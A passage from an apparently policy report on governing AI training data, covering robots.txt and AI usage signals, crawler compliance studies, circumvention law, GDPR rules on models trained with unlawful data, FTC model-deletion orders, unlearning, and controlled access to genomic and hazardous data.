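Disallow: /drafts/
```

The server does not enforce the rules in robots.txt. If GPTBot requested a page in a disallowed folder, the server would normally send it. Crawlers check the rules before fetching a page, so the rules don't affect existing copies. Blocking GPTBot today does not remove last year's copies from OpenAI's storage or stop OpenAI from taking the page from Common Crawl. The website operator also controls the file, even when someone else owns the work. Kneschke could not edit the stock agency's robots.txt, and a novelist cannot edit the one on a pirate site.

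In a video that Southern describes in *Google's Illyes* (2026), Google explained that robots.txt covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content. Yet Google also lets site owners state a rule about use in the same file. They can add a Disallow line under the name Google-Extended to tell Google not to train future Gemini models on a page. No crawler has that name, and Googlebot, the company's ordinary crawler, fetches the page with or without that line.

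A site owner can detect GPTBot ignoring a Disallow line under its own name, because the visit appears in the site's server log. The log looks the same whether or not Google complies with a Google-Extended line, so the owner can't use it to detect a violation.

### Signals about later use

Several groups are now trying to generalize Google's workaround into a usage signal, a machine-readable statement of what others may do with content after fetching it. The table compares the main formats with ordinary robots.txt.

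| Format | Sample line | What an owner can express | What an owner cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | `Disallow: /drafts/` | Which crawlers may fetch which pages | What anyone may do with a page afterwards |
| IETF AI Preferences (draft) | `train-ai=n, search=y` | Yes or no to generative AI training, other AI use and search | A preference about training a classifier |
| Shared training group (draft) | `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` | Which pages are open to training | A preference about live retrieval |
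| Cloudflare Content Signals | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | Yes or no to search, AI input and training | A price or other condition |
| Really Simple Licensing | `<prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>` | Permitted uses, and terms such as payment or credit | Whether a developer has accepted the terms |

The IETF's working group on AI Preferences is drafting a common vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines "AI training" as using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative model. It defines "AI use" as giving the file to such a model as input when the user did not supply it directly, as in live retrieval. A preference about search overrides the others, so the sample line above still lets a search engine train models on the page if those models serve only search. When an owner's signals conflict, the stricter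 one normally applies, and when there is no signal, the preference is unknown. The format is case-sensitive, so "Train-AI=n" with capitals does not express a preference.

The draft does not oblige anyone to comply, and the working group has not reached consensus on it. One section, which the group may still drop, would be useful to an overseer. It would require a developer that distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to the model's training data, or to indicate which uses are consistent with them. This would give anyone who downloads the model part of the lineage record.

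In September 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began adding its Content Signals to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, together with a comment that invokes Article 4 of the EU directive. The default setting allows search, disallows training, and leaves AI input unspecified. This gave millions of sites an opt-out at once, although many of their owners had presumably never thought about it. A court may have to decide whether a default counts as an owner's express reservation of rights.

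The same month, a group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a separate licence file, which can permit search, prohibit training or allow training in return for payment. It is unsettled whether a developer that reads the file and trains anyway has broken a contract or only ignored an offer.

The simplest proposal, which also has the strongest commercial backing, is a shared group in robots.txt that states a site's preference about training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised on 30 October 2026 to read the group this way. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, wrote the draft. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Anthropic had announced nothing by 30 October, though some news outlets count it among the backers. None of the three companies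 honoured the signal at the start of November. Microsoft plans to begin on 1 February 2027, Google is aiming for early 2027, and OpenAI expects to start within months. Because the group governs use and not fetching, a training crawler that respects it will still request the page.

### One crawler for search and AI

A recipe site may depend on visitors from Google Search but not want Google to answer cooking questions with its recipes. If it blocks Googlebot, it also drops out of the search results. If it disallows Google-Extended, it stays in search and keeps its recipes out of Gemini's training and the Gemini app's answers. But Google can still use the recipes in AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, because it treats these as part of search. Until June 2026, the site had no simple way to keep its recipes out of AI Overviews while staying in the search results.

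When a crawler fetches a page once for several uses, an access rule cannot allow some of those uses and refuse others. OpenAI largely avoids this problem by running separate crawlers for search and training. Google has less reason to split its crawler, because few sites are willing to give up Google search traffic by blocking Googlebot.

Competition authorities have therefore intervened. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on it. The CMA opened a consultation in January 2026, and Google said the same day that it was "exploring" an opt-out. By March, Google was "developing" one, according to Search Engine Journal. In June, the CMA imposed a binding requirement and Google began testing the opt-out, which it had released worldwide by the start of September.

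The control gives an owner a yes-or-no choice for a whole site or a section of it, with yes as the default. It restricts use rather than acquisition, because Googlebot still fetches the pages. Owners cannot easily tell what they lose by opting out. The CMA wants Google to report how many people click through from AI features, but the first version of Google's reports showed only how often a site appeared in them. The European Commission opened its own antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether publishers can refuse such uses without losing their place in search.

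The new shared training signal partly brings back the problem of bundling training with other uses. Google will treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, so a site that wants only to refuse training will also disappear from live answers in the Gemini app. Microsoft is keeping training and live answers separate by giving live answers their own preference.

An opt-out protects an owner only if the owner can bear the consequences of using it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar's opinion on this ground. The opinion rests on the premise that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, but Schrepel observes that no competition authority has found this to be true.

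### What sites restrict and what crawlers do

The best-known measurement, now dated, is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections, including C4, a cleaned snapshot of Common Crawl. It found that in a single year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners had used robots.txt to close off about 5 per cent of the text in C4, and 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4. This figure is much higher than the 5 per cent because many owners had prohibited crawling in prose but not in robots.txt, and the Hamburg judges later rejected prose opt-outs of this kind. C4 dates from 2019, so none of these restrictions affected the copies that developers already held.

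Blocking has since become common, at least among publishers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. By May 2025, 60 per cent of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23 per cent in September 2023, while only 9 per cent of the misinformation sites did. A developer that obeys every robots.txt file may therefore end up with a worse corpus. More recently, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news media, found that 41.3 per cent of the sites it crawled blocked Common Crawl's crawler entirely. This was the highest share for any AI crawler it tested, which is unsurprising given how many developers get their pages from Common Crawl.

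Many individual creators cannot use a robots.txt file to opt out of crawling. When Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), most had never heard of robots.txt, and many kept their portfolios on hosting services that did not let them edit the file.

Evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is more limited. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested a series of robots.txt files on their university's websites and observed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely requested the file at all. The study covers one institution and provides little evidence about bots that hide their identity. TollBit, a company that charges AI developers for access to publishers' pages, reported that the share of AI bot requests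 that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent in late 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits commercially from such findings, but they point in the same direction as the university study.

In August 2025, Cloudflare tested whether the AI search engine Perplexity respected sites' crawling restrictions. It registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all crawlers, and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare accused it of switching to a disguised crawler after sites had blocked its declared one. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had misattributed another company's traffic and that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it was not a neutral party, but anyone with a new domain can repeat the experiment.

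A site owner can catch a crawler fetching a forbidden page but has no comparable way to test whether a developer obeys usage signals, because training happens on the developer's own machines.

### Piracy sites and technical barriers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. Providers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the European Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

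Signatories to the copyright chapter promise not to circumvent effective technical barriers such as paywalls when they acquire data, and to keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. They also promise to follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs.

The promise not to crawl listed piracy sites is easy to check, because an overseer can compare the list with a crawl log. It is also narrow, since a shadow library that moves to a new domain may escape the list until an authority identifies the new domain. The promise concerns web crawling, so a signatory might argue that it does not cover books downloaded by BitTorrent, as Meta's were. An earlier draft would also have required signatories to ask questions about datasets they obtained from others, but the final text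 dropped this requirement.

In the United States, circumvention is a legal wrong separate from copyright infringement. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits getting around a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work, and courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defence. In Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), the Federal Circuit required some connection between circumvention and infringement, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in MDY v. Blizzard (2010). A developer sued in the Ninth Circuit could defeat a claim that its training infringed copyright and still owe up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

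In September 2025, record companies suing the music generator Suno added a claim that it had copied songs from YouTube by bypassing the code that protects the site's streams. A defendant in such a case can reply that the code only prevents copying, since anyone may watch the videos. It would argue this because Section 1201 bans the act of bypassing access controls but does not ban the act for copy controls.

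In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York ruled that robots.txt files are not access barriers under Section 1201 and dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its files. He compared a robots.txt file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Under that reasoning, a site that wants Section 1201 protection would need a login, a paywall or software that blocks bots.

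Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies in October 2025, alleging that the scrapers got past Google's defences against bots to collect Reddit posts from its search results, and that Perplexity bought data from at least one of them. To trace how Perplexity was getting the posts, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Reddit says Perplexity was repeating the post's contents within hours.

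## Models built on unlawfully collected personal data

A web page that a developer may copy under copyright law can still contain someone's address or medical history. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects that person regardless of who owns the page. It covers the processing of personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, and processing includes collecting, storing and using that data. A developer therefore needs one of the six legal bases listed in the GDPR both to collect the page and to train on it.

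Consent is one legal basis, but a developer can hardly ask everyone named in a web crawl, so many rely on legitimate interest instead. This requires a three-step test, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the national regulators, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the developer must have a lawful, real and clearly stated interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. Second, it must need the data, with no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect and whether they knew their data was online.

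Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must state why it is collecting personal data, and it may not later use the data, for training or anything else, in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Compatibility under the GDPR depends on how closely the two purposes are related, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards. A hospital, for example, collects notes to treat its patients. Later scientific research on those notes counts as compatible if there are proper safeguards, but a company that trained a commercial product on them would find it much harder to show compatibility.

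Purpose limitation restricts how a company uses personal data, but what it forbids depends on the purpose the company set when it acquired the data. To enforce the rule, a regulator needs the notice or contract from the time of collection and a record of the training runs that used the data. The rule matters most for data that a company already collected for another reason, such as its users' messages. It arguably restricts scrapers much less, since they can name AI training as their purpose from the start.

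### When the original breach carries forward

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a company may run a model if the developer had no legal basis for processing the training data. The EDPB's answer covered three situations.

Suppose first that one company trains and runs the model, and that personal data remains in the weights. The original breach does not automatically make running the model unlawful. Regulators have to decide case by case whether development and deployment serve separate purposes, and how far the initial lack of a legal basis affects deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the breach counts against it in the balancing step. If a regulator orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, it may no longer process that data through the model.

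If a bank runs a model that another company developed, and the model still contains personal data, the bank is responsible for its own processing. The EDPB expects it to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law. The bank should ask where the data came from, whether any came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. It must look more closely when its own use of the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a declaration that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB says regulators may consider the declaration but need not treat it as conclusive.

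A bank can search for published rulings in an afternoon, but it can't trace a corpus whose sources the developer keeps secret. So deployers will probably check for known infringements and learn little about the data itself. A developer that no regulator has investigated may look much the same to them as one that complied.

The result changes if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model. The original breach therefore does not affect that operation. The GDPR does apply to personal data that users later type into the model, but regulators judge the processing of that data separately.

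A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get that data. They should examine the developer's documentation and must not simply accept its claim that the model is anonymous. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings cannot count as anonymous.

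Anonymity can therefore let a company keep much of the benefit of unlawful collection. A developer might scrape a health forum without a legal basis, train a model on the posts, and then prove that nobody can recover any of them. The model could then remain in use. Regulators could still act against the original processing, and the EDPB's list of possible measures includes erasing the model. But once the company has met its burden of demonstrating that the model is anonymous, the unlawful scraping does not make it unlawful under the GDPR for a deployer to run the model.

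Italy has a stricter rule, which the EDPB mentions in a footnote. Article 2-decies of the Italian Data Protection Code bans the use of data processed in violation of data protection rules, so a breach at acquisition rules out later use without a balancing test. The operator of a truly anonymous model could still argue that the ban doesn't cover the model, since the article concerns data.

The EDPB also suggests that developers wait for a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so people can object or ask for erasure while the data is still in files. It sets no fixed length and treats the wait as an extra safeguard that can help a developer pass the balancing step, not as a general duty. Checking the wait would require only the dates of collection and training. But the wait helps only people who know that the developer has their data, and few people whose data is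 collected in a web crawl know this. For scrapers, the EDPB therefore suggests an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins.

### European decisions since the EDPB's opinion

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would start training on public posts and comments by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU on 27 May. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May. On a summary review, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder alternative that would be equally effective. They also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

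Two days before the Cologne ruling, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, noted improvements to the company's notices and objection form. It also required Meta to report that October on how well its safeguards worked. Many of the posts were years old, so users could object before Meta trained on them, but long after it had collected them. The ruling decided only an urgent application, and other courts need not follow it. In April 2025, the Irish regulator also opened an inquiry into whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models.

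EU legislators may settle part of this argument by writing AI training into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. Member states opposed the article in an April 2026 draft, which kept the idea only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated this as final. Industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital gave businesses too little certainty. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that restored the article as 88bis.

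Readers of the Council's text disagree about how much it would change. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' profits would typically override people's rights, and that Article 88bis adds no real safeguards. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) in effect replies that the balancing test survives, because the GDPR provision that the article refers to contains it. Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better, although companies would pass that test more easily once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest. Purpose limitation is a separate requirement from legal basis, so Article 88bis would not by itself decide whether a company may train on messages collected for another reason.

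The Council also wants an exception for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. In Meta v. Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data at the time of collection, a single sensitive item makes processing the whole collection unlawful unless an exception applies. Read literally, that holding would cover almost any large web crawl. According to Cornelißen, the Council's text would allow sensitive data in a training set only if it was there incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

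None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027. In early October, the Parliament's political camps were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The institutions can begin negotiating only after the Parliament has agreed on its position.

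### Model deletion orders in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, and enforces a law on children's online privacy. In several cases it has required a company to destroy models as well as data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to give up illegal profits.

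| Company | Where the fault lay | What it had to destroy | How it had to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collection | Facebook data, and algorithms or equations derived from it | A sworn list of everyone who had received the data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Use and retention | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data created without consent, and models built with users' biometrics | Sworn statements confirming destruction |
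| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collection | Children's data, and models built with it | A sworn statement confirming destruction |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Deployment | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | Sworn compliance reports |

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data through a deceptive Facebook app. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, but the firm also obtained data on another 50 to 65 million, according to Byte Back (2019). The FTC gave the firm ten days to delete the data and any work product that originated even partly from it. By then the order had little practical force. The Benton Institute notes that the firm had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint.

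Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. Users uploaded their photos willingly, and the problem was how the company handled them afterwards. It told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but according to the privacy organisation EPIC (2021), the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* explains that the company also kept photos indefinitely after people deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

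The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. Company officers who swore falsely that it had complied could be prosecuted for perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff who agreed to talk. But the order did not provide for anyone outside the company to test its remaining models for traces of users' photos. Everalbum could train new face recognition models if it first told users plainly what it would do and obtained their express consent.

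WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight and collected their health information without parental permission. The companies paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. They also had to destroy any model built even partly with the children's data within 90 days, according to Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022). The FTC had never used this remedy in a children's privacy case before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

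Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC accused it of failing to take reasonable steps to protect customers from false matches. The proposed order required Rite Aid to delete all photos and videos of consumers connected with the system, and any models derived from them (Mintz, 2024). The FTC mainly objected to how Rite Aid had deployed the system, so it does not reserve model deletion for data that a company should never have obtained.

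In 2024, the FTC ordered the antivirus company Avast to delete browsing data it had transferred to a subsidiary, along with products and algorithms the subsidiary had derived from that data. The agency has since been more cautious. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given another company access to nearly three million users' photos without telling the users or restricting how the company could use the photos. The FTC's announcement describes a ban on misleading users about privacy but does not mention deleting data or models.

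The recipient was Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. In April 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, so it may have profited from them for years.

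On the day the OkCupid settlement became public, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) suggests that the agency may abandon these remedies.

### Deleting a model over part of its data

The argument for deletion is that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. Earlier settlements often allowed this. Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over its privacy controls, but neither had to give up its algorithms. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra complained about this in the Everalbum case, according to JOLT Digest. A large company may treat a fine as the price of the data, whereas deletion removes the product built with it. Deletion can also be the FTC's main sanction where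 the agency has no power to fine.

LexBlog objects that deletion hurts small firms more, since a large company can collect new data and rebuild a model in days or weeks. That is true of a modest face recognition system but much less true of a leading language model, which costs far more to train. The owner of such a model could lose an enormous investment because a small part of the corpus was collected unlawfully.

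The hospital's 50,000 clinical notes make up 5 per cent of the million documents in the invented corpus. Under an order with Everalbum's "in whole or in part" wording, the developer would have to destroy the whole model because of those notes, or even a single one. In the four FTC cases above, the companies had built specialised systems, and the tainted data was closely tied to the product. A general-purpose model takes most of its abilities from other material, so destroying it removes much more than the illegal gain.

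Under the EDPB's more gradual approach, a regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. The regulator can order the company to erase the entire dataset or the model if partial erasure is impossible and the order is proportionate. Relevant factors include the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The Bartz settlement over pirated books similarly required Anthropic to destroy files but not models.

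A proportionate remedy depends on good records of which data went into which model. If Everalbum had not kept such records for its photos, the FTC would have had to accept the company's account or demand that it destroy every model from the period. Regulators could give developers a reason to keep these records by presuming that unlawfully collected data entered every model trained while the company held it, unless the logs show otherwise. Without this presumption, a developer with poor records may face a lighter remedy than one with good records.

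### Retraining and unlearning

The most reliable alternative to abandoning a model is to retrain it. The developer removes the unlawful documents and trains a new model from random weights on the rest. The new model cannot have learned from the removed files, but it may still learn the same information from duplicates, pages that quote the files, or text the old model generated. Retraining costs roughly as much as the original run.

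A developer could return to the last checkpoint saved before the tainted data appeared and continue training without that data. This would avoid much retraining only if the developer introduced the tainted source late in training and recorded when. Developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads the tainted documents throughout training. If k of N documents are tainted and the order is random, the expected position of the first tainted document is (N + 1)/(k + 1). For the 50,000 notes among a million documents, that is about the twentieth document, so the developer would have to restart almost from the beginning.

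A developer can also plan for deletion. It could split the corpus into twenty equal parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If all 50,000 notes were in one part, the developer could discard the model trained on that part, but if they were scattered at random, all twenty models would need retraining. To group the notes, the developer needs source labels before training. However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, so the combined system is usually weaker than a single model trained on everything.

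Machine unlearning usually means changing the finished weights so that the model behaves as though it had never seen certain data, which costs less than retraining. In a common method, the developer trains the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted text while continuing to train it on other text to preserve its abilities. This can stop a model from reciting a patient's name or phone number, but showing that the information is gone is much harder. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material by briefly training a model further, or by storing its weights at lower precision. The ideal check would be to compare the result with a model retrained without the data, but that requires the retraining whose cost the developer chose unlearning to avoid.

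Unlearning also removes little of what the developer gained. A model trained on clinical notes may have improved at interpreting symptoms and abbreviations in general, and erasing one patient's details does not undo that. The EDPB lists unlearning among the ways to reduce harm. For example, people could report that a model repeats their data, and the developer could test whether unlearning fixes it. Resolving these complaints does not make the model anonymous, because the anonymity standard protects everyone in the training data, including people who never complained.

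Output filters are weaker still, because they keep a patient's name out of answers but leave the weights unchanged. The Council's proposed exception would allow a company to rely on such measures for sensitive data it cannot delete. If the developer later publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

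## Controlled access to sensitive and hazardous data

Regulators in the cases above acted after a company had collected its data, and often after the company had trained a model on it. A controlled-access repository sets conditions before it releases any data. It reviews each application for a dataset and gives a copy only to people who accept terms on how they may use it. The terms govern use, but the repository enforces them by controlling acquisition, since a user who breaks them can lose access to its other datasets.

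### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. The donors gave blood willingly, and many understood that it was for diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research offended many Havasupai because it contradicted their belief that the tribe originated in the canyon.

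Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other studies at a doctoral student's presentation at the university in 2003. The tribe sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. The consent form had mentioned behavioural and medical disorders in general, a much broader description than many donors remembered hearing. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the form covered the later research.

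The researchers had not taken the blood by force or theft, so they would not have broken a simple rule about acquisition. To enforce a rule about use, the donors would have needed a clear statement of what they had agreed to and a way to find out what researchers were doing. Controlled-access repositories try to provide both.

### Applying for genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's biomedical research, runs a repository of genetic and health data called dbGaP. NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement sets out the process:

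1. A senior researcher describes the project in one or two paragraphs, and an official who can legally bind the university signs the application. Students and postdoctoral researchers cannot apply.
2. A data access committee decides whether to approve it.
3. The researcher and named staff may use the data for one year, for that project only. A new use needs a new application, and collaborators at other institutions must apply separately.
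4. Before the year ends, the researcher reports how the team used the data and either renews the project or closes it. On closing, the team must destroy its copies and anything derived from them, except for an encrypted minimum kept to support published results.

Data access committees generally check that the proposed use fits the donors' consent, the applicant is qualified, and the project has the ethical approvals it needs (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*). The NIH also publishes the researcher's name and project description, so a donor can compare a later paper with the stated purpose, which Tilousi could not do.

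The one-project limit resembles purpose limitation in European law but is easier to apply because the user has written down a single purpose and a committee has approved it.

### Consent in machine-readable codes

Committees often struggle to interpret old consent forms. Some read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others read it as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. To reduce such disagreements, an international group of genomics organisations developed the Data Use Ontology, a vocabulary of 25 standard terms that software can read. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili et al., 2021) describes two types of term, permissions that state the broad kind of research allowed and modifiers that add limits or requirements, such as collaboration with the team that collected the data.

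Permissions form a hierarchy in which "general research use" includes "health or medical or biomedical use", which in turn includes "disease specific research". A request matches a dataset if its purpose is the same as the dataset's permission or falls within it. Someone studying melanoma can therefore use data cleared for melanoma research, for health research or for research in general. Someone studying human migration can use only data cleared for research in general, unless a dataset specifically allows ancestry research. If the Havasupai samples had carried a code for diabetes research only, software would have rejected all three of the later studies.

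Rahimzadeh and colleagues report a test in which matching software reached the same decision as the human committee on all 51 requests. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. The software also checks only the purpose the applicant declares and cannot predict whether the applicant will keep to it.

By February 2021, repositories had applied the codes to more than 200,000 datasets, but 203,900 of these came from a Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other repositories together had about 2,500. None of the main permissions mentions training a model. *Getting your DUCs in a row* lists a modifier, "No general methods use", that may be the closest term. It excludes research aimed at developing methods such as software or algorithms. A hospital that wanted to allow medical research but forbid training a chatbot would probably have to add its own wording.

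### Violations and sanctions

A research team that discovers a violation must tell the NIH within 24 hours and send a detailed report within three business days of that notice. The NIH can suspend or revoke the team's access to all NIH controlled-access genomic datasets. Losing access is a serious penalty for a genetics laboratory that needs new data every year, but a weak one for a company that has already copied the data it wanted.

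By July 2018, the NIH had approved 42,292 requests and dealt with 38 violations, or about 0.1 per cent, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. These figures are old and count only the violations that came to light. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that the NIH had learned of violations from progress reports, confessions and whistleblowers. The violations included research outside the approved project and access by unapproved people. GAO concluded that the NIH had no procedure for comprehensively monitoring whether researchers complied.

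The repository at least has a record of who received each copy. In one case, an institution discovered that it had submitted data from a participant who had withdrawn from a study. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* reports that 49 users had downloaded the dataset and that NIH confirmed all of them had destroyed it and their analyses. A publisher whose article is in Common Crawl has no comparable list of recipients.

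In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed requiring access controls for more types of human data, including genomic data, personal health data and facial images. Repositories would have to verify requesters' identities and review their requests before granting access, so registration alone would not be enough.

### Models that researchers must delete

In March 2025, the NIH applied these terms to generative AI. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative model trained on controlled-access data as a "data derivative", along with its weights. Researchers may train such a model if the NIH approves that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must not keep it after the project closes. They may not paste the data into a public chatbot. The NIH described these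 rules as interim and, in May 2025, asked for advice on preventing models from leaking data.

The NIH therefore avoids the question of whether the weights contain the training data, which divides copyright courts and complicates European data protection. Its rule covers the model even if nobody could extract any donor's genome from it. The researcher also accepted deletion as a condition at the start, whereas the FTC ordered it as a remedy for wrongdoing.

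The rule makes research harder to check, because a team can publish its results but cannot publish the model for others to test. In its March 2026 comments on the draft policy, the American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body, asked the NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access systems (AMIA, 2026). The agreement also bans the sale of data derivatives but allows commercial products based on knowledge gained from the research. A company presumably could not sell its model but could sell a drug that the model helped to discover.

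### Data as a point of control

Access conditions on genomic data protect the donors. To protect the public, some researchers want similar conditions on data that could give a model dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) makes the general case for controls on data, which could keep specific dangerous material out of training. Governments that want to regulate advanced AI have mostly looked at computing power and at tests of finished models. Limits on computing power restrict how much training a developer can do but not what the model learns, and tests happen only after training. Controls on data could apply at several points, since data passes from producers through collectors and vendors to developers.

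The same paper gives reasons to doubt that this would work. One developer's use of a file does not stop another from using it. Once a file is online, access is hard to restrict, and anyone can copy it perfectly at almost no cost. Attackers can plant harmful material in public sources. Data on a hard drive is also easier to hide than the computing power in a large data centre. A developer could also use one model to generate hazardous synthetic training data for another without any supplier knowing.

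Hausenloy and colleagues propose five measures in response:

- producers would put hidden markers called canary tokens in hazardous documents, and developers would have to search for the markers and remove those documents before training
- developers would have to filter harmful content from their training data
- large developers and data vendors would have to disclose their datasets to an auditor
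- both would have to protect datasets from theft
- vendors would have to verify the identity of customers who buy certain data

Identity checks and protection against theft control who can acquire the documents, while filtering and canary tokens control how developers use documents they already hold. The tokens would work only with developers who cooperate. Anyone else could use a leaked list of tokens to easily find the most dangerous documents, which is presumably why the paper has regulators share the tokens' meaning privately.

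Nearly all these objections are much stronger for data that is already public than for data a laboratory has not yet released. A government cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can set conditions on access to the results of next year's experiments.

### Tiers for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating only newly created data about pathogens and sorting it into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

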